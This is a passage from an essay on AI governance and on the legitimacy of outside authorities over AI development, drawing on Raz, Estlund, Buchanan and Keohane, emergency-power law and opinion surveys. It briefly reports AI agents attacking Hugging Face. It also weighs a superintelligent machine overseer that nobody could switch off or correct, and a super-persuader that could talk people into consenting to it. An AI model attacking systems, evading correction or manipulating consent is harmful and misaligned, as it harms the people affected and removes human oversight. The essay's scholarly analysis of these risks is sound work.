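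The strongest evidence of improvement is how much changed in five months. At the start of July, the AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and the United States and China had no agreed channel for AI incidents. By December, the Office was questioning two of the leading developers, both developers had promised to admit outside evaluators, and the two governments had agreed to warn each other. Progress after the next incident might be even faster, because officials would already have procedures and contacts.

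National measures may also be necessary before an international agreement can work, because a government has to control its own companies before it can make promises about them. A country that collects incident reports, audits developers and tests models will have the staff and information a treaty needs. On this view, the AI Act and the US–China channel are the beginnings of external guidance, like the small first steps Scher and colleagues propose.

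The fishers Ostrom studied at Alanya worked out their own rules by trial and error, which is a reason for some optimism about self-regulation. Developers have started to do something similar by inviting people to watch them. However, the fishers could learn from their mistakes because a bad season did not destroy the fishery. People can learn from an AI accident only if enough of them survive it with the power to change the rules.

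Regulators' speed is therefore a serious problem. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in December the European Commission was still deciding whether to open formal proceedings. Five months is quick for a regulator, but the window in Amodei's September warning was only 6 to 12 months, and in Lifland's it is as short as three. If either is roughly right, a regulator working at this pace will mostly be studying events that nobody can reverse.

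More fundamentally, no measure binds the two leading states. The US and Chinese governments could each force their own developers to pause, but Finland, the European Commission and the UN cannot require either to do so. Trump has rejected international regulation outright. Xi speaks more favourably of cooperation, but China is behind and gives up less by asking the United States to be careful. He has not accepted foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories either. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry its developers even while it discusses safety with Beijing.

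Existing measures are likely to help most with smaller disasters, such as a badly secured test or an intrusion that looks like an act of war. They make such events easier to notice and more embarrassing for the companies responsible. They would do much less to stop a developer that was confident in its safety work, ahead of its rivals and supported by its own government. Such a developer might be the first to build a superintelligence. Congress could change this for American companies by passing the Senate bill, which would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, but the law would also have to cover models that a company trains and uses only internally.

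## By what right an outside authority could rule

The United States and China can each refuse every international measure that existed in December 2026. An authority strong enough to overrule them might prevent a catastrophe, but people could still ask why they should obey it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates the claim an outside authority might make that it does nothing wrong by enforcing its orders from the claim that its orders create a duty to obey. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel to prevent a crash may be right to do so, but the driver has no duty to obey the passenger on the next journey. Most arguments for external guidance are about preventing a disaster, which is not enough to justify a lasting authority.

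### Raz on doing better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the account of authority that best suits a wise ruler. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that people should normally obey an authority if following its orders helps them act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. Its orders then replace their own judgement on the matter.

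Suppose a regulator correctly judges the safety of 90 per cent of models, a developer correctly judges 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 of every 100 models, and the regulator will be right on 27 of those. A developer that obeys only when it agrees will still be right 70 per cent of the time. It can benefit from the regulator's better judgement only by obeying when it disagrees.

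Raz's account does not exempt a developer that would prefer to race, because the reasons that count include its duties to other people, regardless of what it wants. Raz also thought the main ground of political authority was the ability to coordinate people. If two developers would each wait provided the other did, an agency that tells both to wait serves both, even if its staff know less about AI than they do.

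The same account limits what an authority may do. Being better at judging the safety of models gives an agency no authority over housing or medicine, so Goertzel's AI Nanny would need a separate justification for nearly everything it did. Raz also allowed that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well. A man should choose his own friends, for example, even if government psychologists might choose better ones. This is a good reason to keep an overseer out of most of life, but it gives little support to letting one company decide whether everyone else survives.

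People must also be able to know that the authority meets the test. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that this condition is a problem for Raz's theory, partly because good results may justify only acting *as if* an authority were legitimate. The condition is harder for the distant authorities to meet. People could check a treaty agency's past judgements against later events, but they could not follow most of the AI Nanny's reasoning, and cosmic norms have no known track record to check.

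A further objection is that a person can do better by obeying someone who plainly has no right to command. The philosopher Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would run it worse than anyone else. Following orders helps George do what he has good reason to do, but it seems perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. Similarly, if a superpower seized the world and set up Turchin's AI Police, everyone might have reason to obey it because they would be safer, but that would not give the superpower a right to rule.

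### Estlund's objection to rule by the wise

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe it, but does not entitle the doctor to operate without permission.

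In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argues that if some reasonable citizens could doubt the experts, nobody can expect every citizen to accept expertise as a ground for enforcing decisions. He does not require agreement from people whose objections are crazy. Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) makes clear that he thinks there can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" is not enough to make someone one.

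Bryan Caplan, who warned about world government, replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that knowing best seems a much better basis for ruling than having more supporters. He also suspected that Estlund's test of general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy was right.

Estlund's objection defeats the simplest case for rule by an older civilisation or a superintelligence, which is that it would know better. The objection does not rule out every such ruler. If an AI had given correct, checkable warnings for decades, its claim to expertise might be one that no reasonable person could reject. But the warnings would show only that it was good at predicting danger. How much risk people should accept for a cure for cancer depends partly on what they value, and no record of predictions would settle that. Peter, in *Political Authority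 and Expertise*, adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. A superintelligence might have it, but people would need some of it themselves to be sure.

The critical review *Estlund on Epistocracy* finds that Estlund's argument does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. It offers a more modest reason for caution: the available options may depend on who is choosing, so a wiser ruler can get worse results. Suppose an expert council would pick the best plan available to it, and an elected body only the second best available to it. If developers hid their work from the council but cooperated with the elected body, the council's plan might stop 60 per cent of dangerous projects and the elected body's plan 80 per cent.

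Neither objection applies to advice. Another civilisation or a machine could tell humanity everything it knew about AI without having any right to rule.

### Consent and democracy

John Locke thought that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Few people have ever been asked for their consent, but Locke suggested that they give it tacitly by staying in a country. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship against his will does not consent to the captain's authority by declining to jump into the sea. Some citizens who dislike their government can emigrate, but nobody could leave a world authority, so staying would be even weaker evidence of consent.

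If an authority needed everyone's consent, the most reckless developer could veto it. Under *functionalist* theories, no one has this veto, because some tasks, such as keeping the peace, are so urgent that a government may perform them without unanimous agreement. Preventing extinction seems to qualify under any such theory. A. John Simmons, who defends the consent view, objects that a country that annexed its neighbour would still seem to have done wrong even if it governed justly. Anyone who agrees should think the same of a well-meaning civilisation that took over the Earth and stayed.

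Urgency also does not determine who should act. Amnesty International does valuable work, but it cannot demand dues from people who would rather give to Oxfam. A functionalist can reply that some tasks require a single coordinator. This is plausible for limits on AI, because if two agencies set different ceilings on training, developers could choose the looser one. But even if only one agency should set the limits, it does not follow that it should be Turchin's intelligence service or a council of two governments.

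According to democratic theories, people who disagree but need common rules can choose them by a fair vote, which gives each person an equal say. Anyone who then ignores the result claims more than an equal share of power. On this view, a developer that builds a superintelligence against the wishes of most people wrongs them even if the system turns out to be safe.

Such a vote would be hard to hold worldwide, because there are no global parties or shared public debate, and countries have very different amounts at stake in most international rules. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses how equal votes become questionable when stakes are unequal, and notes the advantage of letting states choose whether to enter agreements. The objection about unequal stakes is weaker for extinction, in which everyone has roughly the same stake. It still applies to the details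 of a treaty, because a country that makes AI chips has far more to lose from a limit on production than one that buys a few.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* sets out a compromise in which an international body is legitimate to the extent that representative states agreed to it in fair negotiations and it does not undermine basic human interests and rights. Under this compromise, other states should respect a reasonable refusal to join, but not an irrational one. A government that wanted to continue the AI race would presumably call its own refusal reasonable, and the compromise includes no one to judge whether it was.

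AI could also make consent less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or if an AI guardian approved the deal. A machine overseer with this ability could persuade people to vote overwhelmingly for it, so the vote would have to come before it gained the ability.

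### Buchanan and Keohane's test for a global body

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for a standard that existing international bodies could realistically meet. Mere agreement between governments is too weak, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, because a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on. World democracy is out of reach. They propose four main tests:

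- **Ongoing consent.** Democratic states that respect rights continue to support the body.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Integrity.** What it does broadly matches its own rules and aims.

A body can fall somewhat short on one of the last three and still have a claim to support. It must also be accountable, which requires standards, information about whether it is meeting them, and someone able to penalise failure. Being accountable to the wrong people is not enough. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Outsiders must therefore be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who holds the body to account and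 whose interests count.

The MIRI draft treaty does well on comparative benefit if its premise about the danger is correct. Its claim to ongoing consent is weaker, because most members would have no vote on amendments and little real freedom to leave. Integrity would also be a constant worry. Buchanan and Keohane cite a finding that during the 1990s the International Monetary Fund systematically relaxed its lending rules for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI agency run by two great powers would be under similar pressure to treat their allies leniently.

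Openness is harder for an AI agency than for a trade body. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a body is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. But an AI agency could not publish a method for building a superintelligence. It could publish its reasons for each decision and let independent scientists check the parts it keeps secret. Critics would have to trust those scientists. That is a real loss, but much better than having to trust the agency alone.

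Their standard is also meant for bodies that do not generally use force. An agency that could authorise the bombing of a data centre would be acting more like a state, so it should have to meet a stricter test.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply democratic standards to AI. They object that people often judge AI governance only by its results and neglect how decisions are made. They distinguish governance *of* AI, which a treaty body would carry out, from governance *by* AI, which would include a machine overseer. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties that legitimacy requires. A reader who rejects the democratic minimum can reject this conclusion, but would then have to explain why good results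 are enough.

### Emergency powers

A person who accepts all these tests might still set them aside if a superintelligence were a month away. Bostrom and colleagues want governance that can make and enforce global decisions much faster than countries usually negotiate treaties. They also mention the alternative of slowing AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep pace. Slowing down early would therefore reduce the need for emergency powers later.

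Buchanan and Keohane allow that people might reasonably treat a seriously flawed body as legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be grim enough, and if it had the means and the will to correct its flaws. A treaty agency could meet the third condition, but a machine that nobody could switch off or correct would fail it, no matter how grim it would be to do without it.

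Legal systems have long tried to limit emergency power. A Roman dictator normally served for no more than six months, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar broke the custom. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It never lets a government suspend the bans on torture and slavery. On the same principle, an authority facing an imminent superintelligence could justify shutting down a training run and seizing the chips, but not taking over the food supply.

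It is harder to decide when the emergency is over. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should lapse unless the legislature renewed them every few months, by majorities that rose to 80 per cent. Just over a fifth of the members could then end the powers by refusing to renew them.

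Ackerman designed these expiring emergency powers for terrorist attacks, after which the immediate danger usually passes, but the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI would remain. If the powers lapsed on schedule, developers could resume the race, and if the powers lasted until the danger had gone, they might never end. It would be sensible to let the exceptional powers, such as seizures and secret orders, expire quickly, and to put any lasting limit on training into an ordinary treaty or law that people could debate and amend. A separate body should decide whether to renew the exceptional powers, because the authority that holds them has a reason to prolong the emergency.

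### Kant, Wendt and the world state

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that states, if they followed reason, would give up their lawless freedom as individuals had and form a world republic. But states did not want one, and he feared that one power would take over the rest instead. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so the result would be a "soulless despotism" that eventually collapsed into anarchy. He settled for a voluntary league of free states, which could help prevent war but could not compel its members.

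Kant thought that a government's laws weaken as its territory grows. AI and modern communications would let a government watch distant provinces as closely as its own capital, so size might no longer have this effect. That would remove one objection to a world state, but it would also remove the collapse that Kant expected to end a despotism, which makes the risk of permanent tyranny worse.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that two forces will eventually produce a world state. As weapons become more destructive, war between independent states becomes less tolerable. People and states also struggle for recognition as equals, and they will not reliably get it until a common authority protects them all from violence. Wendt guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years. States could keep their cultures and much of their own government,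 but would lose the right to make war on their own.

Wendt expects a world empire built by conquest to be unstable because its subjects would go on demanding recognition, but an AI police force might be able to suppress them. *Realists* in international relations also object to his argument, because they think states care mainly about being stronger than their rivals and cooperate only superficially. Even if Wendt is right that a world state will form, a process that takes a century would finish too late for a superintelligence that arrives within a few decades. Inevitability would not make a world state legitimate either, so its rulers would still have to answer Estlund's question.

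### The risk that developers impose

The present arrangement also needs a justification, because a few companies are taking a risk on behalf of 8 billion people who never agreed to it. Even a one in 1,000 chance that their work causes human extinction would mean 8 million expected deaths among people now alive.

Everyone imposes risks on strangers, as companies might point out. Drivers do it every day without asking permission, but they mostly impose similar risks on one another, under laws their own country made, and insurance compensates many of the victims. The girl in Azerbaijan imposes no comparable risk on an AI developer in California, and she has no vote there. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if superintelligence goes well. That would make the gamble fairer, but it could not compensate her if superintelligence went badly and killed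 her.

A better reply is that stopping also affects people who were never asked. Someone with an incurable disease might want developers to hurry, and a ban would overrule that person just as the race overrules the girl. Defenders of either policy therefore have to justify it to the people it harms.

AI companies lack the consent of the people their training could endanger. This best supports a narrow authority that only limits dangerous training, because stopping a company from endangering people takes less justification than governing those people.

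### Opinion surveys

Surveys suggest that many people would welcome such limits.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 adults in Britain | Banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults in the United States | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% chose either "not until proven safe and controllable" or "never" |
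| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Trust in various powers to regulate AI effectively | Median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China |

The first two sponsors campaign for strict controls, which is a reason to look closely at their questions. Some people may take "smarter-than-human" to mean a dangerous machine like those in films, while others may think of a good calculator. The American figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, so it does not show majority support for either. The samples are large enough that chance should move the results by only about two points, but different wording could move them much further. None of the sponsors asked people to weigh a ban against a delayed cure or a higher risk of war.

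Such answers are evidence of whether people believe an authority is legitimate, the sense of legitimacy that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces to Max Weber. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern a policy and not the body that would enforce it. Buchanan and Keohane stress that agreeing on the need for some institution is different from agreeing that a particular one deserves support. The MIRI draft, for example, would put in charge the United States and China, the two powers that people in Pew's survey trusted least. Pew did not ask about a joint council, which might inspire more confidence than either government alone.

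Surveys cannot establish a right to rule, since a majority can support an unjust government. They are not consent either, because people who answer a pollster do not bind themselves to anything. But they do undermine the defence that the public has tacitly accepted the present AI race. In the American survey, only 5 per cent favoured continuing fast, unregulated development.

### Accountability, appeal and removal

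Anyone who doubts that an authority is wise or well-meaning will care most about whether people can correct it. National law gives people the best means of correction, but only within the country that makes it, since foreigners who share the risk cannot vote there. In the table, the treaty body is the one in the MIRI draft, and the machine overseer is Goertzel's AI Nanny.

| Authority | Whom it answers to | Chance to appeal | Chance to remove it |
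|---|---|---|---|
| Another civilisation | At most, its own members | Only if it chooses to listen | None |
| Cosmic norms | Nobody, since they have no known officials | None; people can only revise their guesses about the norms | People can stop following them, unless they have built a superintelligence that enforces them |
| Machine overseer | Nobody, once it holds power | People can make suggestions, but the machine judges them | None, unless its builders add an off switch that people control |
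| World authority | Whomever its constitution names | Its own courts, if they stay independent | Elections, if it continues to hold them |
| Treaty body | The American and Chinese governments | Review by a council on which either government has a veto | Those two governments could end it together; other members can only leave |
| National law | Voters, in a democracy | Courts | Elections or repeal, in a democracy |
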